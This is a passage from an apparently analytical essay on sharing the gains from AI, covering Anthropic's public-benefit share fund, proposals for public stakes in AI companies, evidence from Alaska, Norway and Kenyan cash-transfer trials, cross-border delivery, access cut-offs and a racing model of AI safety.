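Anthropic's plan is smaller and involves a single company. The fund would start with 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a similar variant of the Windfall Clause, which would oblige a firm to create shares for a non-profit once its profits or market value passed a certain level. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could decide not to add any shares. The fund's potential size also depends heavily on how the 50% rises are counted. If the company grew to ten times the baseline, the fund could reach 41% of the shares with each step equal to half the baseline, but only 15% with each step equal to 50% growth on the step before.

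When Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October, the commitment still needed shareholders' approval. A month later, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, still described it as a pledge. It makes sense to treat it as one until Anthropic reports that the shares have been transferred.

The stake is already worth a lot on paper. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, when the shares rose 17% from the offer price of $83. They closed the next day at $88.91, according to Zinner, which implies a value of about $1.6 trillion. A 5% stake would then be worth $80 billion, or about $240 for each American and just under $10 for each person on Earth. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the shares were about 45% above the offer price, which would make the stake worth around $108 billion, or $13 for each person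 on Earth. If the fund spent 5% of that each year, the $5.4 billion would pay for Horizon 1000 about a hundred times over.

Anthropic decides how much of this reaches anyone, because the fund is a company it wholly owns. Any dividend on the shares the fund holds goes from Anthropic to its own subsidiary, and the public gains only when the fund passes shares or cash to someone outside. Anthropic says it chose this structure over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to non-profits or direct payments to particular groups of people. That flexibility could be useful if AI suddenly puts many people out of work, but a charity would be safer for the recipients, since charity law would make it very hard for Anthropic to take the shares back.

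EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted three days after the announcement that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists non-profits, communities and research on AI's economic effects among the fund's purposes. Anthropic's board ultimately controls a wholly owned fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other three. Nobody outside the company gets a vote. This structure offers better protection than a board that answers only to investors, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

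Anthropic has gone further than it had to. It says the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit, and its founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. When Google went public in 2004, it pledged about 1% of its equity and profits, and it honoured the pledge the following year. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. An outsider could run a simpler test now by asking Anthropic to transfer the shares to an independent body with a published purpose.

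### Should the state own AI companies?

Critics of public ownership worry that the state would regulate companies whose success it depends on. If voters were expecting $1,000 a year from AI dividends, a government would hesitate to delay a profitable model that might be dangerous. The profits tax already creates this conflict, but a half share and an annual cheque would make it much stronger. To address this, the Sanders bill would require the commissioners to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition and environmental sustainability as well as solvency. The directors they put on company boards could pursue those goals even at the expense of profit, which might make the companies safer but would also make the $1,000 dividend less likely.

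Defenders see the votes as the main benefit. A tax gives the public money after a company has decided what to build, while a shareholder with half the votes can block the decision. Sanders said he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments, which goes beyond what OpenAI has proposed. It is less certain that the commissioners would speak for the public. The president would appoint them from lists that congressional leaders submit, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. They couldn't own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. These rules offer decent protection against private corruption, but less against a president and a congressional majority who agree on what they want AI companies to do.

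Another objection is that the fund could increase pressure for bailouts. The bill forbids the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but a later Congress could use other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if the failure cut every household's payment. Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The Treasury wouldn't have paid for its shares, but families who relied on the payment would lose income. Pension savers, who own many of the existing shares, would also lose money, after already giving up half of their claim on the companies. Payments vary even from an established fund. Alaska's, which invests oil revenue, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

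Even so, a public stake is useful insurance for people who own no AI shares. If AI takes a translator's job, it will probably also raise the value of AI companies, so a share of those companies would pay the most when the translator is most in need of money. The idea has support well beyond Sanders. President Trump said in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public", and Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President Vance said Trump supported a public stake.

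A public fund could get most of that insurance without running the companies. According to Zinner, Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. A government could hold similar shares, leave safety to a separate regulator, and invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it. It would still have a financial reason to regulate the industry lightly, but that reason would be much weaker if it owned 5% or 10% of each company rather than half. A smaller stake would also be less likely to scare off investors whose money the companies need.

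## Paying out the money

Suppose a public fund owns AI shares worth $108 billion, about the value of Anthropic's pledged 5% in early December 2026. If it spends 3% of that annually, it can give away about $3.2 billion a year.

| Who gets the money | How many | Amount each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth | 8.2 billion people | 39 cents a year |
| Everyone in extreme poverty | Nearly 700 million people | About $5 a year |
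| Everyone in Rwanda | 14 million people | About $230 a year |
| Poor households, paid once | 3.2 million new households each year | $1,000 |

Transfer fees could use up most of the 39 cents. Even a fund this large has to decide whom to pay, whether to give the money to households or public services, whether to pay it in lump sums or regular payments, and whether to spend it now or save it.

### Cheques or public services

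Cash payments let each household decide what to buy, but a single household can't buy a clinic or a vaccination campaign. Of the two best-known public wealth funds, Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend, while Norway's helps fund the government budget.

Alaskan voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982, according to Fortune (2023). The fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Each year the state can withdraw 5% of the fund's average value over five years. This draw is $4.0 billion for the current budget year and supplies more than 60% of the revenue that legislators can spend as they like. They decide by simple majority how much goes to dividends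 and how much to state services.

A bigger dividend therefore means less money for schools, unless the state raises taxes or spends its savings. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depends on the yearly budget like other spending, so legislators argue about it every year. In 2021 the governor wanted $2,350 a person, and a compromise budget set it at $1,100 (Alaska Public Media, 2021). In April 2026 a state House committee voted for about $3,800, which would have taken nearly half of Alaska's $3 billion emergency savings. Senate leaders wanted $1,000 (KYUK, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026). The House then passed a draft budget with a $1,500 dividend and a one-time $158 million for schools (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). The final payment was $1,200, including $200 of energy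 relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

Alaska has about 740,000 people, so a $1,000 dividend takes less than a fifth of the draw even if everyone qualifies. In 2024 legislators set the dividend at 25% of the draw, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024), but they didn't keep to that share. Some residents spend the money on a holiday, while others need it for groceries, which can be very expensive in Alaska (Fortune, 2025). An AI fund could reduce the uncertainty for such families by fixing the split in founding rules that a simple majority can't change.

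Norway spends its oil money through the government budget instead of sending cheques to citizens. The state puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund, and each year the government withdraws enough to cover the gap between its other revenue and its spending. Over time, withdrawals should match the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government estimates at 3%, though it says they should be well below that in a normal year. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), which makes it about 25 times as large as Alaska's. The proposed 2027 budget would spend 608.4 billion kroner of it, or 2.7%, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is more than $10,000 for each Norwegian, which they would receive through hospitals, schools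 and pensions. In 2026 the fund paid for about 27% of the central government's budget.

Norway's approach works well where people trust the state to spend the money, and it avoids a yearly argument over the size of a cheque. Alaska's dividend reaches people public services may miss, and it gives every resident a reason to notice if politicians mismanage the fund. A country without enough clinics probably needs some of both, because cash is of limited use to a family with a sick child if there is no clinic nearby.

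### Equal shares or payments by need

Equal payments are easy to run because nobody has to prove that they are poor, and voters who receive a payment are more likely to defend it. But each person gets little, as the 39 cents shows. Paying only the poor gives each recipient more, but they have to be identified, and singling them out may turn neighbours against each other. Neighbours may also be worse off if the recipients' spending pushes up local prices.

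Egger, Haushofer and colleagues tested this in rural Kenya in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, and the researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part, with the rest serving as a comparison. Between 2014 and 2017, each household received its money in three instalments over eight months. The money covered about 75% of a family's expenses, according to Common Dreams, an American news site. The payments totalled more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output, so any effect on prices should have been easy to see.

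Prices hardly rose. Recipients consumed and owned more, and households and firms that received nothing also gained substantially. Each dollar that arrived increased the local economy by an estimated $2.50. Recipients spent money in local shops, and the shopkeepers spent their extra income in turn. Many of these businesses could presumably serve more customers without hiring anyone or charging more, as a grain mill that stands idle half the day can.

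This weakens the objection that targeted payments hurt the people left out. It also suggests that a fund that can't afford to pay everyone could compromise by paying every household in the poorest districts. The fund would miss poor people elsewhere, but it wouldn't need to check anyone's income.

Need can also depend on timing. For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) went back to the same villages and collected data on more than 100,000 births. Their January 2026 revision estimates that the payments cut deaths before age one by 48% and deaths before age five by 45%. Lambert (2025) reported for NPR that roughly 40 of every 1,000 babies in parts of rural Kenya die in their first year. A 48% reduction would save about 19 of them.

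Mothers worked 53% less around childbirth, and 45% more births took place in hospitals. The effect on deaths faded rapidly when the money arrived more than three months from the birth. Births rose by 10% for a while, but a change in who was having children can't explain the fall in deaths, because deaths fell most in households that got the money after the pregnancy had begun.

On these figures, paying 50 expectant mothers a total of $50,000, which is Horizon 1000's budget for one clinic, would prevent about one infant death. The families would also get the other benefits of the money. The estimate comes from one Kenyan county, and the gain would probably be smaller where fewer babies die or where there is no hospital nearby. Still, a fund that wants to save newborns should time its payments around births. It should also measure deaths directly. Deaths fell most in households whose spending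 rose little, so a survey of spending would have missed much of the benefit.

### A lump sum or a regular payment

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, compared three ways of paying people in rural Kenya:

- $22.50 a month for 12 years;
- $22.50 a month for two years;
- a single payment of $500.

After two years, each person in the monthly groups had received $540, close to the value of the lump sum. Villages with the 12-year payment had more businesses and higher business earnings than comparable villages with no payments. The lump sum increased both at least as much, while the two-year payment increased them noticeably less.

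The lump-sum recipients opened more businesses and earned more from them than the people promised 12 years of monthly payments, according to Michigan Public (2023), even though those payments totaled $3,240, more than six times the lump sum. One likely reason is that useful investments often require a large sum at once. A $200 sewing machine costs nine months of payments, and it is hard to save $22.50 every month when the children are hungry and no bank will lend. The difference between the two monthly groups suggests that expectations matter too, since someone who knows the money will continue can afford to risk some of it on a business.

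The results cover only 2018 to 2020, so the 12-year group may still overtake the others. They also provide little evidence about a translator in a rich country who has lost her job to AI and has rent to pay every month. If she gets $12,000 at once and spends it badly, she has nothing left to live on. A fund could therefore make lump-sum payments where people lack the money to start something, and monthly payments where they have lost a wage. Where it's unclear which would suit recipients better, the fund could let them choose.

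### Whether people stop working

The Kenyan payments didn't reduce the total amount of work, although people moved from wage jobs to working for themselves. In a richer country, people may be more inclined to take time off.

Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested this in Texas and Illinois, in a trial partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In the results, published in 2024, labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower in the first group, and its members worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They received $11,400 a year more than the second group, so they lost about 13 cents of other income for each extra dollar. They were still much better off, but raising a recipient's income by $10,000 would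 require paying roughly $11,500.

Alaska's yearly dividend provides evidence on how a permanent payment to everyone affects work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar trends before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours while others found work in the shops where Alaskans spent their dividends. But hardly anyone can give up a job for $1,000 or $2,000 a year, so the result may not hold for a payment large enough to live on.

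Trials like those in Kenya and the United States also leave out the effects of raising the money through taxes. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. Taxes that large could discourage work and investment, but nobody in Texas paid more tax because of the trial. The Kenyan villages gained $2.50 for each dollar partly because the dollar came from abroad. If Kenya's government had taxed shoppers in Nairobi to pay for it, shops there would have lost sales.

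The length and scale of a trial also matter. People who know a payment will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs, but might leave them if it were permanent. They might also use a permanent payment to retrain, so the effect on employment could go either way. If millions of people cut their hours at once, employers would have to raise wages or automate more. And if spending rose across a whole country, people couldn't keep prices down by buying from the next town.

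These gaps are much smaller when AI profits go to people in another country. A fund that sends American AI profits to Rwandan villages would bring in outside money, as GiveDirectly did in Kenya, so the Kenyan results are a better guide to such a fund than to a basic income that Americans pay for themselves. At home, the worry about lost work also depends on how far automation has gone. If AI has already taken most of the jobs in an occupation, a payment that lets people leave it does little harm.

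### Spend now or invest first

By the end of 2025, Norway's fund had earned 13,457 billion kroner from its investments, according to Norskpetroleum's *Management of revenues*. The state's total net income from oil and gas since 1996 came to about 13,000 billion in 2026 prices. If Norway had spent the oil money as it arrived, it would have had none of those investment returns. Alaska's fund has earned $114.5 billion since 1977 and paid out $51.4 billion of it, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

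Paying people indefinitely from investment returns takes a lot of capital. At a 3% return, paying someone $1,000 a year requires about $33,000, or $470 billion for all of Rwanda. Saving that much would leave today's poor without help, and money earning 3% takes 24 years to double. The gains in Kenya suggest that a fund for very poor people should spend early. Investing first makes more sense for a fund meant to protect workers from AI, because most of the job losses may still be ahead.

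Norway can tax oil profits at 78% and still have an oil industry because its oil fields can't move abroad. An AI company can build its next data centre in another country, and its engineers can follow. Oil also brings in cash, which Norway invests in thousands of companies and many bonds. A fund that starts with a gift of AI shares has everything in one industry and may receive no dividends.

Norway's rule can make public spending rise and fall with the markets, as the IMF has warned. *Stress testing*, by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's fund, models an "AI correction" in which spending on AI fails to raise productivity and investors lose confidence. The fund's shares would lose 53% of their value and its bonds would gain 10%, leaving the whole fund down 35%. The 608 billion kroner that Norway plans to spend from the fund in 2027 would then be more than 4% of its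 value. To get back to 3%, the government would have to find about 180 billion kroner elsewhere, or roughly 8% of its budget.

The managers present this as unlikely, but a milder version would be enough to upset a household budget. The German broadcaster DW reported that AI shares fell sharply in June and July 2026 before many recovered. A slow recovery would be harder to withstand. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, said that "a lost decade would be the ultimate test of the fund model", as quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*. Tax revenue might fall and unemployment costs rise at the same time, so the government would be most tempted to overspend from the fund when it could least afford to.

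A fund of only AI shares would probably lose more than 53%, because it would have no bonds to soften the fall. Alaska's method of averaging over five years would give recipients time to adjust. In the table below, a $100 billion fund falls to $47 billion and stays there. For simplicity, payouts don't change the fund's value.

| | Fund value | 5% of current value | 5% of five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
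| Before the fall | $100 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Year of the fall | $47 billion | $2.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| One year later | $47 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Two years later | $47 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Three years later | $47 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Four years later | $47 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |

With averaging, families lose about a tenth of their payment in the first year instead of half. But the fund pays out $5.3 billion more over four years, which is 11% of what it has left.

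Alaska's fund is split into two accounts, which creates a risk that a new fund can easily avoid. The state can make its yearly draw only from the earnings reserve. At the end of June, that reserve held about $14 billion beyond the draw already committed, enough for three or four more years. If it ran out, the state could be short of money for dividends and services while tens of billions sat in the main account. The fund's trustees want to merge the accounts and have the constitution limit withdrawals instead.

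The managers of an AI fund could reduce the swings in its value by gradually selling AI shares and buying other shares. But displaced workers would then lose some of the insurance that AI shares give them. A fund for displaced workers should therefore keep more of its AI shares than one that pays for Rwandan clinics, which need a steady income.

### Getting the money across borders

Most AI profits arise in the United States and a few other countries, whose voters decide how to tax them and where to spend the revenue. Even Norway, one of the most generous donors, planned to spend only 56.6 billion kroner on foreign aid in 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *The National Budget 2026*. That is about a tenth of what it took from its sovereign wealth fund for its own budget.

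The simplest way to share AI profits abroad would be to tax them and increase aid. Dennis and colleagues doubted that voters would agree, since only five of 31 donor countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Only four did in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026): Norway (1.03%), Luxembourg (0.99%), Sweden (0.85%) and Denmark (0.72%).

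Total aid fell by 23.1% that year, the largest drop on record, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of the donors' national income. American cuts made up three quarters of the fall. Donor countries' direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3%. The OECD projects a further decline of 5.8% in 2026, but its projections can be too optimistic, as in 2025, when aid fell by more than it had expected.

The donors' economies grew by 1.7% in the year they made these cuts, so faster growth from AI wouldn't necessarily bring more aid. Donors also choose which needs to fund. Counting money from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, and the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Donors spent another $23 billion of the aid total on refugees inside their own countries. If every donor met the 0.7% target, aid would rise by about $295 billion a year, roughly 90 times what the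 fund at the start of this section could spend.

Poorer countries would depend less on aid if they could tax AI companies themselves. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, and on a plan to let the countries where customers live tax some of the profits of the very largest companies. The second measure needed American support and has stalled. President Trump disowned the deal in January 2025, and a year later the countries in the talks agreed to exempt multinationals based in America from the main parts of the minimum tax, which would benefit the leading American AI companies. The UN is negotiating a separate tax convention, due to reach the General Assembly in 2027, but the United States walked out of those talks in February 2025.

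Even if the stalled part had taken effect, it would have done little for Rwanda. It would have applied to a quarter of a company's profit above 10% of revenue. Suppose an AI company makes $20 billion of profit on $40 billion of revenue. Its profit above 10% of revenue is $16 billion, so the countries where it has customers could tax $4 billion between them. If Rwandans accounted for 0.01% of its sales, Rwanda could tax $400,000. At a rate of 25% it would collect $100,000, which is what Horizon 1000 spends on two clinics. Dividing the same tax revenue among all countries by population would give Rwanda about 17 times as much, but only governments whose people are poor have a strong reason to propose that.

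A gift of shares to an international fund would avoid both problems, because the fund wouldn't need a new vote in Washington every year. The donor would still have to make the gift once, and doing so early is easier, as with the Windfall Clause.

### Choosing who delivers the money

Money can reach people in a poorer country through its government, through an international fund, or through direct payments to their phones. Dennis and colleagues argue that outsiders who pay people directly are deciding how to divide resources in someone else's country, which is harder to defend as the sums grow. They also see concerns about transparency and political interference when the money goes to a government.

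The losses can be severe. The economists Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson compared budgets with schools' own records in Uganda and found that, in the early 1990s, schools received on average only 13% of the grants the central government had meant for them. Direct payments can be stolen too. In 2023 GiveDirectly reported that people including its own staff had stolen about $900,000 from its programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

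| Channel | Where money can go missing | Who can hold it to account | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Between the treasury and the clinic or family | Voters and courts, where they work | Everyone the state serves, including people without phones |
| International fund | In administration, and again if it pays through governments | Member states, often dominated by donors | Many countries, but slowly |
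| Direct mobile payment | At enrolment, through false names or stolen SIM cards | The donor; recipients have little say | People with a phone, a registered number and an agent nearby who has cash |

Mobile payments reach more people than AI does, because they work by text message on a basic phone without internet. They still miss people without a phone, and may miss women whose husbands control the household's only phone. A programme can pay for basic phones, but it also needs a way to reach people who are too old or ill to use them.

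An international fund would have to decide how to divide money between countries. If each country got the same amount, Rwanda would receive about 100 times as much per person as India. Dividing the money in proportion to population would remove that unfairness. Dividing it by the number of poor people in each country would send more where it is needed most, but would depend on poverty surveys that some governments rarely carry out.

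The fund would also need a host institution that donors are willing to finance. In 2025 donors cut their core contributions to the UN by 27% but increased those to the World Bank by 6.4% and to regional development banks by 11.9%. Raising money for a new AI fund would probably be easier through one of these banks, although poorer countries tend to have more votes at the UN.

The channels can also work together. In Rwanda, the health ministry could receive the money for clinics, since it has to run them, while families could receive their payments by phone under an agreement with the government. The government would approve the rules for who qualifies, and an independent auditor would call a random sample of families to ask what they had received. With a few thousand calls, the auditor could tell within weeks if a large part of the money was missing.

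## Limiting misuse, dependence and broken promises

Criminals could use a shared AI system to attack a hospital, and a foreign government could switch off a system that people depend on. An auditor's phone calls can reveal that money has gone missing on its way to families in Rwanda, but they can't prevent such an attack or restore the system. Protecting against one of these dangers can also make the other worse. For example, a supplier that can close an account in seconds to stop an attack can cut off a clinic just as quickly.

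### How the risk of misuse depends on what a scheme shares

Dennis and colleagues say wider access to AI could make misuse easier, including cyberattacks, automated disinformation, intrusive surveillance and help with biological weapons. These harms can cross borders, and poorer countries have less money to deal with them.

Cash adds the least risk. A recipient could spend it on chips or hackers, but the same is true of any income. The risk of sharing data depends on its contents. A collection of Kinyarwanda speech might help a fraudster imitate a voice, while detailed data on dangerous pathogens could enable far more damage. Open-weight models are the hardest to control, because a user can train away the safeguards on a private machine and nobody can recall the copies. A narrow tool such as a clinic assistant is much safer to share, which is one reason Dennis and colleagues recommend starting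 with such applications.

When a model stays on its owner's computers, the owner can check who the customers are, watch for suspicious requests, limit how far customers can modify the model, and close accounts. The people running a compute pool can do something similar, because they already know who its users are, and the cloud company can often tell a large training run from ordinary use by the pattern of computing. Future chips might have controls built in, but Dennis and colleagues think these need much more research.

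A rule based only on the size of a computing job would work badly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes regulating AI systems trained with more than 10^21 calculations and banning those above 10^24. At 40% of full speed, a single H100 chip would pass the lower limit in about a month, and the 10,000-chip pool described earlier would pass the upper one in three days. Even the largest award through Britain's entry route would allow about 14 times the lower limit. Regulators would have to oversee many harmless projects, while someone removing the safeguards from an existing model could stay well below the lower limit. A pool should therefore closely check very large jobs and jobs of any size in risky fields such as virology.

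### Who gets the strongest models

Some models are so good at finding security flaws that their developers don't offer them to everyone. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic limited it to about 200 organisations, including the US government (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). This kind of staged release gives the people who maintain important software time to fix its flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool. They may not get long, since open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months.

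Organisations outside the group still benefit when a company repairs a program they use. But nobody in the group has much reason to check a records system that Rwanda's health ministry built for itself. Repairs can also increase the danger for users who are slow to install them, because attackers can study an update to learn what it fixed and then look for machines without it.

When the US government restricted access to Mythos in June 2026, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. If rich allies can lose access, a security team in Kigali could hardly expect better treatment. A benefit-sharing scheme could ask the developer for a few places for a regional team in Africa. If the developer refused, the scheme could pay an organisation that already has access to check the software of African hospitals and power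 companies. The hospitals and companies would get the repairs without anyone sending the model abroad.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, mainly to hold back China, and Japan and the Netherlands help enforce the restrictions. Such rules can also affect countries that are not US rivals. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each until the end of 2027. A 10,000-chip pool would have used a fifth of its host country's allowance. The same rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

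Export rules can change in months and a pool takes years to plan, so its organisers should get any licence they need before paying for chips. The contract should entitle them to a refund if the government blocks delivery. They can make a licence easier to get by letting inspectors count the chips regularly, since one worry behind the controls is that buyers will resell them. Renting computing time abroad avoids the import problem, but the host country can cut off access.

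### When access stops

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

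Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Two weeks later, South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms. By 1 July it had lifted the controls, still without explaining them, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

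The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but that is a long time for a clinic whose staff rely on an AI assistant. The customers had done nothing wrong, and good relations with Washington didn't protect them. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) describes the technology industry's shock for readers in Canada, one of America's closest allies. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so an assistant built on an older one would have been unaffected. Designers of a public service can get the same protection cheaply by making sure the service also runs acceptably on an older model.

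A government could also cut off access to get its way. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading AI state might help a country build its health service around foreign AI, then threaten to withdraw the AI unless the country changed an unrelated policy. It could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Even well-meant safety measures can reduce a recipient's control over its own projects, for example if shared chips report their users' activity to a foreign monitor.

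In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make the broader criticism that "sharing" can reproduce dependence, and that talk of "benefits" can hide how much the profits owe to resources taken from poorer countries. As long as the United States and China control the technology, schemes that either country designs will tend to strengthen that country's position. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to genetic resources and outer space, where decades of promises to share did little to change who held power. They want poorer countries to bargain together, perhaps led by India, because AI companies want access to its enormous market.

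The criticism is strongest against gifts that the donor can switch off. It is weaker against gifts that leave something behind.

| What the recipient has | How it could lose it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits or subscriptions | The supplier or its government ends access, perhaps within hours | A notice period, and a tested backup from another country |
| Chips on its own soil | The seller refuses repairs, software updates or replacements | Spare parts and local technicians |
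| Downloaded weights | Nobody can take them back, but the model becomes outdated | Engineers who can adapt it and move to another |
| Yearly payments | The donor stops paying, as many aid donors did in 2025 | A reserve large enough to cover a year or two |
| Shares or cash already transferred | The country where the account is held freezes it | Accounts in more than one country |

Buying from several suppliers helps only if the same event is unlikely to stop them all. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting off a ministry in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If both suppliers are American and the main risk is an order from Washington, the chance of losing both could be close to 5%.

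A local backup needn't be expensive. On the earlier estimates, renting enough chips for 1,000 clinics would cost about $130 a clinic each year, plus the cost of staff. That is little compared with Horizon 1000's $50,000 a clinic. The clinics would need to practise with the backup, and somebody would have to test its medical advice as carefully as the main system's. Full independence would cost far more. Rwanda won't make its own advanced chips, so a sensible aim is to keep essential services running while it looks for a new supplier.

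### What happened to COVAX

COVAX, the main international scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines, shows how a pooled purchase can fail even when nearly everyone supports it in public. Gavi, the World Health Organization and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine research, set it up in 2020. Countries would pool their orders, donors would pay for the poorest countries' doses, and every country could start by vaccinating the fifth of its people who most needed protection. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022.

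Rich countries signed their own contracts with manufacturers in 2020, while COVAX was still raising money. Some ordered enough to vaccinate their people several times over, and those orders took up much of the early supply. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the government stopped most vaccine exports, and the institute didn't resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Rich countries promised to donate spare doses, but many of those doses arrived late or close to expiry.

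COVAX had contracts with manufacturers, but stronger ones could have fixed the number of doses due each month, guaranteed COVAX a place in the queue, and penalized manufacturers for serving other customers first. Binding pledges from donor countries could have set delivery dates and a minimum shelf life. But no contract with the Serum Institute could have overridden the Indian government. To reduce that risk, COVAX needed manufacturers in several countries. It also needed cash much earlier to reserve its place in the queue.

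A compute pool faces the same problem whenever chips are scarce. Suppose a cloud company promises 10 million GPU-hours at $1 each to a pool for African developers, and an AI company then offers $3 each for the same hours. The cloud company gains $20 million by breaking its promise. A $5 million penalty wouldn't stop it, but a $25 million penalty probably would. The pool should ask for the larger penalty in the contract, pay a deposit early, and buy some of its hours in another country. It should also expect to pay more for these terms, since the cloud company gives up the chance to sell to a higher bidder.

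### Sharing to slow a race

So far, the leading state or company has had little reason of its own to keep its promise. The leader could also share access or money in exchange for the recipient accepting limits on dangerous AI. Sharing might even make the leaders more careful, if it means that losing a race to build AI would hurt them less.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explain the idea with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

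A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)*s* to the second team. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2 and overtake, which is worth about *s* − 0.2. The second team gains nothing by overtaking if e × *s* is at most 0.2, so the leader can choose *s* = 0.2/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

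| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | None |

The leader takes fewer risks when its rival minds losing less, because it no longer has to hurry to stay ahead. Sharing the gains is one way to make losing more bearable. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a profit-sharing pledge to the model. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and the teams mind the money going to good causes by an amount *d* (measured like enmity), the pledge multiplies e by

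(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

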